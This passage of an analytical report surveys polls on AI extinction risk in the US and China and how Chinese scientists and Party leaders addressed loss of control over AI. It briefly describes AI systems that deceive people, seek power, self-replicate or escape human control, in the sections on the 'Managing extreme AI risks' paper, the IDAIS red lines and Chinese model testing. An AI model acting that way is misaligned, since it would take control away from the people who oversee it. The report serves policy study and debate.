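Rethink Priorities found less support than YouGov when it asked later that month, with 51% in favour, 25% against, 20% neutral and 4% unsure. Its question referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and mentioned that others disagreed. Rethink Priorities suggests that this more neutral framing explains the gap, but that isn't fully convincing, because 60% still supported a pause under YouGov's third wording, which also presented both sides. Differences between the two panels may have contributed. In both polls, at least twice as many people supported a pause as opposed it.

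Support for a pause was steady for the rest of the year, at 56% in YouGov's June poll and 58% in late August. More drastic proposals had less support. The AI Policy Institute found 49% support for a "legally enforced" pause. When Public First asked in March 2023 about banning new research into AI altogether, 24% thought it a good idea and 48% a bad one. People could support a pause without much fear of extinction, for example because they were concerned about jobs or fake videos. In Rethink Priorities' data, people were more likely to want a pause if they expected AI to do more harm than good or worried more about AI generally.

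### What changed people's minds

General concern about AI jumped between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023, but the timing fits more than one cause. In those eight months, millions of people tried a chatbot, and newspapers reported on GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. Events in Washington are unlikely to have been the main cause, because opinion moved in Britain too. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival rose suddenly in 2023, after six years of tracking. But Britons had the same chatbots and read much the same warnings, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

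At least at first, people who used chatbots were more likely to fear extinction. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the users were not just more anxious in general. But the users were probably younger, and young people were more concerned about AI anyway. People who already thought AI was important may also have been more likely both to try it and to read about its dangers.

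Later polls are evidence against the idea that using AI makes people fear extinction. Dreksler and colleagues found that AI use and awareness were steadily increasing, yet concern about extinction fell during 2024. By August 2026, frequent users no longer differed much from the public as a whole. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans, although its question was about AI in general rather than extinction.

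The Existential Risk Observatory tried to test the effect of news directly in three 2023 studies listed by AI Impacts. Alexia Georgiadis examined how well various media items raised awareness of the risk among Americans and Dutch people. The other two studies, at least one of them by Otto Barten, looked at the effect of recent news items and at how media exposure affected support for a moratorium and government intervention. AI Impacts notes that the Observatory campaigns for caution, so it had an interest in finding that publicity works.

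Experiments like these can show that an article or video changes what people say shortly after seeing it, but they do not establish that news coverage caused the national trend. A paid participant reads or watches the whole item, while most people see a headline at best. Someone who names AI as a cause of extinction a few minutes after reading about it may only be remembering the article, in which case the answer is hardly unprompted. To estimate the effect on the country, researchers would also need to know how many Americans saw such items and how long the effect lasted.

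Elsey and Moss happened to survey Americans on 2 and 3 June 2023, just after the extinction statement had made headlines around the world. While 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, daily worry about AI had hardly changed since April. The probability of superiority was 52%, where 50% means no change, and the uncertainty interval included 50%. The coverage therefore did not make Americans much more worried within days, though it may have had a slower effect or brought AI to mind more readily without making people anxious.

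In the discussion below *Pulse 2024*, Moss says that people who agreed with the extinction statement gave as reasons experts' warnings, the *Terminator* films, and their own impression that AI was learning faster than people could handle. He adds that the surveys did not directly examine why worry was growing.

Extinction may not have been the main reason Americans worried about AI. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 data, daily worry was more closely linked to expecting more harm than good from AI than to expecting extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. This suggests that people were more easily stirred by harms they could picture. It doesn't show that they rejected the argument about existential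 risk, because a message can fail to mobilise people who believe it.

Chatbots and news coverage together most likely caused the jump in early 2023. Chatbots made AI a subject that ordinary people had opinions about, and the warnings gave them something specific to fear. No study has measured how much each contributed. The later decline in concern about extinction is even less well explained. Elsey and Moss suggest that worry about AI may level off as people get used to powerful language models, which would fit the decline, but they have not tested this.

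### Polls in 2025 and 2026

Concern about extinction soon rose again. YouGov (2025) found that 37% of Americans were concerned in March 2025 and 43% in June, and the figure was 45% by April 2026. The share expecting AI to affect society negatively also rose, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. According to Semafor, nearly four in ten people in the same survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. The earlier improvement in Gallup's results makes it seem less likely that YouGov's low point at the end of 2024 was a fluke.

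Concern about AI grew most among young people. Pew found that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in June 2026. Jobs are one likely reason, since 73% of under-30s now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier.

The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people, or was likely to become so, fell from 63% in April 2023 to 54% in the spring of 2026, even though AI had improved enormously in the meantime. Concern about extinction was about the same in both years. Many people who say they are concerned may therefore be thinking of dangers other than superintelligence, such as terrorists or armies using AI.

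In a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity when the pollster raised the possibility, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

Unprompted awareness had risen to 34% before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, since the Existential Risk Observatory had published that round by the end of August. Its post offers a personal guess that the rise was due to faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" of widely reported incidents.

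Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September, soon after Coxon's resignation caused alarm. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. People on the right and the left, classified by their 2024 vote, were equally likely to choose "almost certainly", but 58% on the left and 44% on the right wanted to pause AI development. Rethink Priorities had found no such political divide over a pause in 2023. Overall, 48% supported a pause, slightly below Rethink Priorities' 51% in 2023 and well below YouGov's figures from that year, though the questions were different.

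Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, far above YouGov's 45% in April. The alarm in September may have contributed to the difference, but so may the wording, because it is easier to be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause the end" of the human race. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about everyday life hardly changed. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with the 55% that Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March.

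Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents worried more about people misusing AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Most members of Congress who proposed rules on catastrophic risk had also put misuse first. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

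## Chinese scientists and the Communist Party leadership in 2023 and 2024

From 2023, Chinese scientists who feared losing control of advanced AI spoke to much larger audiences, often alongside Western colleagues. By the end of 2024, the Party's leaders were using some of the same words, but it is hard to tell how far they shared the fear.

### Scientists and company heads speak out

On 10 June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum on AI safety at its annual conference. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that co-hosted the forum, describes it in *AI Safety in China #1*. Sam Altman called for cooperation with China, including Chinese researchers' help with alignment, and Geoffrey Hinton explained why superintelligence might arrive sooner than he had expected. Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discussed how countries could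 agree to cooperate before a race to AGI began.

Huang Tiejun, the academy's head, spoke about how hard it would be for people to control something more intelligent than themselves. He had been mostly hopeful about such a machine in 2015, but now he argued that people knew too little about building safe AI to consider the question settled. Like Altman, he was warning about a technology that his own organisation was trying to advance. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, the academy had built Wudao, one of China's first large language models.

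Two weeks earlier Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, had called for countries to prevent a loss of control over advanced AI. As far as Concordia AI knows, no head of a major Chinese technology company had mentioned this risk in public before. Li spent most of the speech on the benefits of large models. He also gave another reason to join international talks, saying that only countries that took part would have a say in the rules.

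Some Chinese experts also signed the Western open letters of 2023. Zeng Yi signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to cooperate on AI, so it had reason to choose encouraging quotations. In July 2023, Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. He said that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades.

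Zeng advises the Chinese government but spoke as an expert. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke for the government at the same meeting. He wanted the world to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". He also accused an unnamed developed country, plainly the United States, of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' progress. Chinese officials have often combined these two messages since.

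### "Managing extreme AI risks" and the red lines

In October 2023, 24 researchers published a paper on managing AI risks. A revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), appeared in the journal *Science* the following May. The researchers noted that companies are trying to build general systems that can act and pursue goals on their own. They warned that such systems could adopt harmful goals, deceive people and gain influence until nobody could take back control, and that the result could be the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". They wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics, and governments to register the most advanced models and test them for dangerous abilities.

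Four of the 24 were Chinese, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*: Yao, Xue Lan, the political scientist Gao Qiqi and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua University. Xue and Gao both sat on the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. They could not make the government adopt the proposals, but officials were already asking them for advice.

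Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also convened the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) that October, with Russell and Yoshua Bengio, at Ditchley Park in England. In a joint statement, the participants said that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked governments to agree on red lines and make sure any system that crossed one was shut down.

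They drew up the red lines at their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself autonomously
- seek power
- help people develop weapons
- carry out cyberattacks
- deceive people

Helping with weapons is a form of misuse, but self-improvement, power-seeking and deception come directly from the argument for superintelligence risk. The Beijing signatories included Xue, leaders of the Beijing academy, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Zhang Peng, the head of the AI company Zhipu. ByteDance's head of research also signed, but only in a personal capacity.

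IDAIS met again in Venice that September, and in Shanghai in July 2025. The list of statements can exaggerate how many people were involved, because the same few names recur. Concordia AI calls the group small but influential. It also found that only two of the eight unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West since 2022 focused on frontier safety.

In July 2024, at the government-supported World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao described advanced AI as "a new species" far more powerful than people and said it would eliminate them if they did nothing (Singer and colleagues). Few scientists in either country have described the risk more starkly. It is unclear how worried Yao was before ChatGPT.

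### Warnings in the Party's own newspapers

Gao Wen, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in 2018, published articles in two newspapers in November and December 2023. One newspaper is under the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, and the other is under the Party's Publicity Department. Concordia AI reports that he named the "extinction of humanity" as a possible result of AGI and called for AI to be safe, controllable and aligned with human values. Around the same time, Zhu Songchun, who directs an AGI institute in Beijing, told delegates to the country's main political advisory body about the risk of losing control. He proposed giving AGI a value system, which he called a "heart".

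These articles are better evidence than an international statement because Gao had no foreign audience to impress in a Party newspaper, and its editors were willing to print the word "extinction". But he was not campaigning to slow AI down. According to Sheehan, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility at the July 2024 conference where Yao spoke of a new species. In February 2025 the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published his article *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. He probably believed both that AGI could be catastrophic and that China should hurry to develop AI.

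Others in the state system discussed the subject more briefly. An engineer working for a committee of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, wrote that losing control of AI could be an existential risk, but most of the article was about threats to political, military and economic security. The minister of state security was more worried about ChatGPT as a tool of "cognitive and public opinion warfare".

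### Research on safety

Chinese laboratories also published more technical work on AI safety. Concordia AI counted about 130 papers and preprints, with substantial contributions from Chinese authors, on the safety of large models and of AI used in science. An average of six a month appeared from April to October 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the next six months. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), which uses an updated database, puts the rate at about seven a month in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024.

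The increase is real, but it only loosely measures concern about superintelligence. Researchers at Tianjin University tested models for power-seeking and self-awareness, but many other papers dealt with making chatbots follow instructions or resist users who try to trick them. A company would want that even if its engineers thought superintelligence was impossible. Research on large models of every kind also boomed after ChatGPT, so nobody can tell whether safety took up a larger share without knowing how many papers on large models Chinese researchers wrote in total.

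The Chinese government spent little on AI safety research. In its first call for projects on aligning models with human values, the national science foundation offered about $400,000 in total, and two of the six topics were about safety. Concordia AI told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research.

Companies published less than universities, but some of their leaders spoke about the risks. In June 2024 the head of the start-up Baichuan compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and the head of Moonshot AI said that a model might develop its own intentions.

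### What the official texts commit anyone to

Between October 2023 and November 2024, Chinese leaders issued or agreed to five texts that touch on loss of control or catastrophic harm.

| Date | Text | Key wording | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Nothing binding |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Governments continue research and dialogue |
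| February 2024 | Security standard for generative AI | "Long-term" risks, including deception and self-replication | No measures against these risks |
| July 2024 | Decision of the Third Plenum | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | The Party and government create a system of unspecified form |
| November 2024 | Agreement between Xi and Biden | Humans, not AI, control nuclear weapons | A political promise by both countries |

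Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, China's overseas investment scheme. Its clause on human control is addressed to organisations that research and develop AI. Sheehan notes that the clause echoes the science ministry's 2021 Ethical Norms, so the top leadership had endorsed as a principle a phrase that came from a committee of experts. This is the clearest case of the Party leadership adopting the scientists' language. But the phrase was as ambiguous as before, and most of the initiative covered other subjects, such as national sovereignty, every country's equal right to develop AI and a larger role for the United Nations.

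Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and a former AI researcher, attended the British summit at Bletchley Park. China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration, which covers accidents as well as misuse by describing harm that could be "either deliberate or unintentional". Wu called for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have more of a say. The British government had decided to concentrate on frontier risks and to invite China, despite strong criticism at home, so China chose neither the subject nor most of the wording.

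The February 2024 standard reveals more about domestic priorities. A government committee on cybersecurity standards wrote it to guide the *anquan* reviews that companies must pass before they offer a chatbot to the public. The standard mentions that AI might one day deceive people, replicate itself or help users carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these risks. Its requirements for content are exact. A company must check at least 4,000 samples of its training data, and 96% must be acceptable. A draft from October 2023 also required 1,000 test questions with a pass rate of at least 90%, and its list of 31 risks began with content that violates "socialist core values".

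The government enforces these reviews. By the end of 2024 it had registered 302 AI systems under its July 2023 rules, and regulators test each model before its release. But while drafting the rules, officials dropped some of the strictest requirements, such as that training data be "truthful and accurate". They also apparently exempted research systems not available to the public, so the rules would not cover a dangerous model kept inside a laboratory.

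In October 2023 ten government departments finished a system of ethics reviews for science and technology that was binding on laboratories. It requires independent experts to review certain projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger safety or health, before development begins. As written, these rules went further than the American executive order of the same month, which did not require projects to get approval. But seven months later, Concordia AI could find little information about how companies and institutes were carrying out the reviews.

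### Talks with the United States

Xi and President Biden agreed to begin official talks on AI when they met in November 2023. According to the American account, they "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems". Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and published few details. The director of the American AI Safety Institute took part, and Concordia AI infers that the talks may have covered catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

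The concrete result was the nuclear agreement of November 2024. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended seeking this commitment from China, which took more than three years to obtain. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, saw it as a foundation for further work on AI risk. The agreement is valuable in its own right, but it addresses a decision that governments might hand to a machine, not the risk of a machine taking control without anyone's permission.

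### The Third Plenum

The Party's Central Committee holds a Third Plenum about once every five years to set economic and social policy. The July 2024 plenum approved the sentence on AI oversight. The official English translation uses "safety", while translators of some earlier documents chose "security". Sheehan translates the Chinese more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

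The best clue to its meaning is its position in the document. It comes in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety, disaster relief and biological hazards, and immediately after a call for stronger cybersecurity. AI-generated content appears in a separate section. From this, Sheehan concludes with confidence that the leaders were referring here to large-scale threats to the public, not to content.

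Later commentary was less consistent. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but none of the dangers particular to frontier AI. A People's Daily article that Singer and colleagues attribute to a senior official in Jiangsu province called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. The study guide told Party members to "abandon uninhibited growth" that sacrifices safety, according to The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024). Xi and other top leaders edited the guide, as a speaker explains in *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

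### Concern, diplomacy or control?

In August 2024 Sheehan saw "mounting evidence" that China shared the concern about extreme risks. By his account, eminent scientists became worried, officials consulted them, and the Party began to issue clearer statements. He added that the leaders had not said which risks they meant. The Economist went further, calling the plenum Xi's clearest signal yet that he took the "doomers" seriously. It also mentioned a letter Xi had sent in June praising Yao's work, but the letter is weak evidence, since Xi could honour China's only Turing Award winner without agreeing with him about extinction.

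There is also plenty of evidence that the Party leadership was not focused on frontier risks. In May 2024 Concordia AI, which would have welcomed more attention to these risks, found that the top leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger safety and security, "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". The government's annual work report that March announced a programme to spread AI through the economy but did not mention AGI. The science minister, Yin Hejun, described AI as the new focus of competition between great powers. Policy advisers often quote an old Party maxim that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

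*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the Party more harshly, as treating AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and rivalry. This may well be true, but it isn't evidence against the leaders fearing a loss of control, since a party that depends on AI to govern has an additional reason to worry about losing control of it.

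Each of the sceptical explanations fits some of the texts. A wish to help write international rules would be enough to explain the Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley signature. Content control explains nearly all of the February standard. Neither explains the plenum decision well, because the Central Committee wrote it mainly for Chinese officials and dealt with content elsewhere. The maxim about development is compatible with real concern, since leaders can fear an AI disaster but fear falling behind the United States more.

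By the end of 2024, the leadership probably regarded AI as a possible source of large disasters, and some of its advisers certainly feared extinction. There was no good evidence that the leaders themselves were thinking about superintelligence. Their later actions are a better test, because sincere concern should eventually have led to funding, staff or rules that burdened Chinese developers.

### A safety institute without staff

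Britain and the United States had announced government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit. Chinese experts spent much of 2024 discussing whether China should have one, and rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai hoped to lead it. In February 2025, at an event beside the Paris AI summit, they presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing bodies that includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing academy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leading figures, and Fu Ying has publicly championed it.

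Its founding document proposes early warnings for AI systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version also refers to existential risks, so the organisers did not add the words just for foreign readers. When France and India set up their own institutes the month before, neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control.

Singer and colleagues believe that the people behind CnAISDA are sincerely worried, but that the government supported them mostly to take part in global discussions. The organisation's design supports this view. It had no staff or budget of its own, its website was only in English, and, unlike the British institute, it did not test models. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which draws largely on the same research,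 notes that many observers had expected the plenum decision to produce a body to supervise Chinese models, but that China had so far created a platform for talking to foreigners.

At the World AI Conference in July 2025, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, confirmed that CnAISDA had government support. However, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international AI organisation in Shanghai would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

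### What companies promised

In May 2024 Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers made at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to publish the level of risk at which they would take further safety measures. That December an industry alliance guided by the Chinese government announced a domestic version with 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek. These companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models and advance research on frontier safety.

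The alliance and CnAISDA presented a revised text in July 2025. Signatories now also promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings. The new text did not define the frontier risks, and it no longer mentioned AI agents. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that five companies had joined the original 17, while AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. Both may be right if the official website lists every company that has ever signed.

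According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them as of late 2025, and compliance by companies in other countries was also uneven. The alliance published 43 examples of how its members were carrying out the domestic pledge, but Concordia AI found them too general to show what any one company did.

State-backed researchers did more. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe AI risks, and the laboratory tested 18 leading models for signs of dangerous abilities such as strategic deception and self-replication. This testing was similar to the work of the British and American institutes, and the laboratory used British software to do it.

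### Loss of control as a lower priority

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, helps write AI standards and runs safety tests. In November 2025 it published a method for prioritizing AI risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT gave "medium-low priority" to AGI becoming self-aware and escaping control. The harm would be very severe, but CAICT thought it unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries ranked higher, at medium.

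CAICT took the danger seriously enough to recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation. In February 2026 it added deception and loss of control to its main set of safety tests, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The weakness of its method is that it postpones work on dangers that are not yet likely, some of which may take the longest to solve. If Zeng is right that making superintelligence safe could take decades, the danger's low likelihood in the next few years is a poor reason to delay that work.

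Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in 2025 that China needed a comprehensive AI law, followed by a "safety valve" that would let the central government suspend the development of AI systems that threatened human survival. He acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether such a law was needed. The government had announced plans for one in 2023 but no longer treated it as urgent by late 2025.

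### Xi Jinping on loss of control

The Party's leaders were also becoming more explicit about AI's risks. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI needed safety measures as a car needs brakes. In April the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary cited "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and an emergency response system. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the session, warned in Shanghai three months later that AI that controlled its own training could develop beyond what people could predict or control. No public record shows whether he had given the Politburo the same warning.

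State media also published the views of the most worried experts. In February 2026, a People's Daily commentator interviewed Zeng about superintelligence and why safety should come first. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the headline "Better slow than sorry", though the newspaper added that the views were not necessarily its own.

On 17 July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked how people should "get along with thinking machines". He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

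Writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies knew of no earlier occasion when Xi had applied the phrase "loss of control" (失控) to AI specifically, though he had used it in January about future technologies in general. Unlike the leaders' usual word "controllable" (可控), the phrase is hard to read as a reference to political control or to a preference for Chinese technology. Xi also distinguished risks "inherent" in AI from secondary ones, which could indicate worry about flaws in the models themselves.

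Even so, Arcesati did not think the speech showed that China's leaders feared misaligned AI as Western safety researchers do. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal suggested a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power in a world full of AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group linked the change to China's progress in AI. In Lu's view, officials could regard the dangers of the most advanced systems as remote while Chinese models lagged behind, but had to address them as China approached the frontier. Lu thought that doing so also helped China look like a credible leader, but left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

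Most of the speech was about growth, open-source AI and help for developing countries. Xi offered those countries 5,000 training places and announced that the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had been established in Shanghai. He also objected to "overstretching" national security, which Fortune (2026) linked to American restrictions on the technology China can buy. The diplomatic motive clearly remained. But Xi could have appealed to developing countries in the same way without mentioning loss of control, as Chinese leaders usually had in earlier years.

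Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies could publish. Some signs of this followed. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, and that the cybersecurity standards committee had produced a third version of its AI safety framework. By late October the government had introduced export controls on AI, but they did not stop Chinese companies from publishing their models for anyone to download. Arcesati had warned in July that such controls might reflect fear of losing valuable technology to foreigners as much as fear of the models.

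China and the United States also resumed official talks, launching a new dialogue on AI in May 2026. They were still working out its next steps after Xi met President Trump in the autumn.

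## Public opinion in China and how it compares with the United States

Every large survey that covers both countries has found Chinese respondents far more hopeful about AI than Americans. It is much less clear whether they are also less afraid of superintelligence, because few polls in China have covered the question and none of those used a representative sample. The most detailed answers come from students at two universities in Beijing.

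### The 2024 survey of students

Between 18 and 20 April 2024, Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. They recruited students through each university's "Treehole", an online platform that only current students can use (Corvino and Li 2024, *Survey*). They paid each respondent a random amount between 3 and 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80) through WeChat, China's main messaging and payment app. Students had to give a WeChat ID to collect the money, which stopped people from answering twice under the same account. They also asked respondents which university they attended, checked their IP addresses and discarded answers from outsiders.

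About 60% of the respondents were men. Neither university publishes its ratio of men to women, but Corvino and Li estimated from indirect sources that it was similar to the sample's, so they did not weight the results. They took most of their questions from American polls, so the results can be roughly compared.

| Statement or question | Students who agreed | Students who disagreed | American adults who agreed, 2023 |
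|---|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% | 70% |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% | n/a |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Developers should pause large AI systems for six months | 35% | 43% | 51% to 61% |
| Worried about AI's effects in daily life | 31% | 49% | 28% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 61% | n/a |
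| AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 64% | 44% |

The remaining students were neutral or unsure. (The article's opening summary drops digits from two of these figures, and gives 31% for regulation.)

The 17% figure is the closest to a measure of superintelligence risk awareness, but its meaning is a little uncertain. The question, as printed in English, was how worried students were that AI could eventually threaten the human race, but the published results are the share who agreed that it could. A student who thought the threat was real but remote might have agreed without being worried. The American figure comes from YouGov, which asked how likely AI was to end humanity. The 27-point gap is probably too large for wording alone to explain, but it is only approximate.

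The strong support for regulation is little evidence that the students worry about extinction, because the question did not mention a danger. The 85% figure would also be unremarkable if nearly all of the same students think the government should regulate any new technology, so it would help to know how many do.

Corvino and Li also asked students to rank two sets of risks. Among possible causes of human extinction, "misaligned" AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But among the risks of AI itself, existential risk received the second-most first choices, behind surveillance and loss of privacy (27%) and ahead of misinformation, inequality, political tension and bias.

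The questions offered different alternatives. A student who considers nuclear war more likely than an AI catastrophe would rank AI lower on the first list, but the second list didn't include nuclear war. The first question was also about likelihood and the second about concern, and someone can reasonably worry more about a small chance of extinction than a large chance of biased software.

The 17% of students who saw AI as a threat to humanity could, almost by themselves, have made existential risk the second most common first choice, since surveillance came first with only 27%. The full rankings fit this explanation. When Corvino and Li combined all the positions that students gave each risk, existential risk dropped to third, behind misinformation, as one would expect if some students ranked it first and many others ranked it low.

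Americans had also ranked AI last among causes of extinction when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question in 2023, so the low ranking by Chinese students isn't evidence that they are unusually relaxed about the risk.

Daily worry is another exception to the general pattern. Corvino and Li copied this question word for word from Rethink Priorities, and the students worried about as much as American adults had a year earlier. Of the questions compared, this one has the closest wording and shows the smallest gap. The match may be partly luck, though, because Americans had become more worried by the summer of 2024, and the students seem to have had a neutral answer option that the Americans did not.

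Elite students are also hard to compare with all American adults because they differ in age and education. Their youth probably doesn't explain why they were so unconcerned about extinction, since young Americans were more concerned about it than older ones in 2023. Their education may matter more. Tsinghua students, who reported knowing more about AI, were less likely than Peking University students to expect it to surpass human intelligence.

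### Other Chinese polls

Two older polls come from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing research group founded by Zeng Yi, the scientist who later warned the UN Security Council about extinction. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the first, which collected 1,032 valid responses to a questionnaire open to anyone between May and July 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The poll defined "strong AI" as human-level AI and superintelligence together. Of the respondents, 68% thought strong AI would pose an existential risk to humanity, and 77% thought people should develop it anyway.

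At least 45% must have held both views, unless many people skipped one of the questions. Gao Wen and his co-authors expressed the same combination in their 2021 paper on AGI, and it was evidently common among people who followed the subject. When respondents described the risks in their own words, they most often mentioned being unable to control strong AI. They wanted it mainly for higher productivity and an easier life. Most thought strong AI would not arrive before 2050.

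This poll can't show what the Chinese public thought in 2021, because the researchers circulated it through WeChat, partly among their own contacts, and 29% of respondents worked on AI as scholars or developers. Sixty-three respondents, some of whom may also be in that 29%, held honours from China's leading AI and computing societies. The poll is more useful as evidence about specialists. Among those with honours, 72% saw an existential risk, slightly more than in the whole sample, so Zeng and the few other scientists who warned of it in public were not the only specialists who held that view.

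The second poll followed the pause letter of March 2023. According to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), 566 people had answered online by 4 April. Of these, 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. A further 31% opposed a pause, and 30% thought it would not work.

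Chinese support for a pause was well below the level in American polls. However, American pollsters did not offer "it would not work" as an answer, so some Americans who doubted that a pause would work may have said they supported it. Among the Chinese respondents who took a side, supporters slightly outnumbered opponents. Supporters wrote that large models were opaque, that developers might lose control of them and that they might threaten human existence. One opponent called the letter calling for a pause "just a show".

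In the poll, 91% of respondents wanted compulsory rules on ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in public services, and 86% expected large models to be good for society. The sample was again far from typical, because 92% already knew what large AI models were only four months after ChatGPT's release. Zeng, who helped run the poll, had signed the pause letter.

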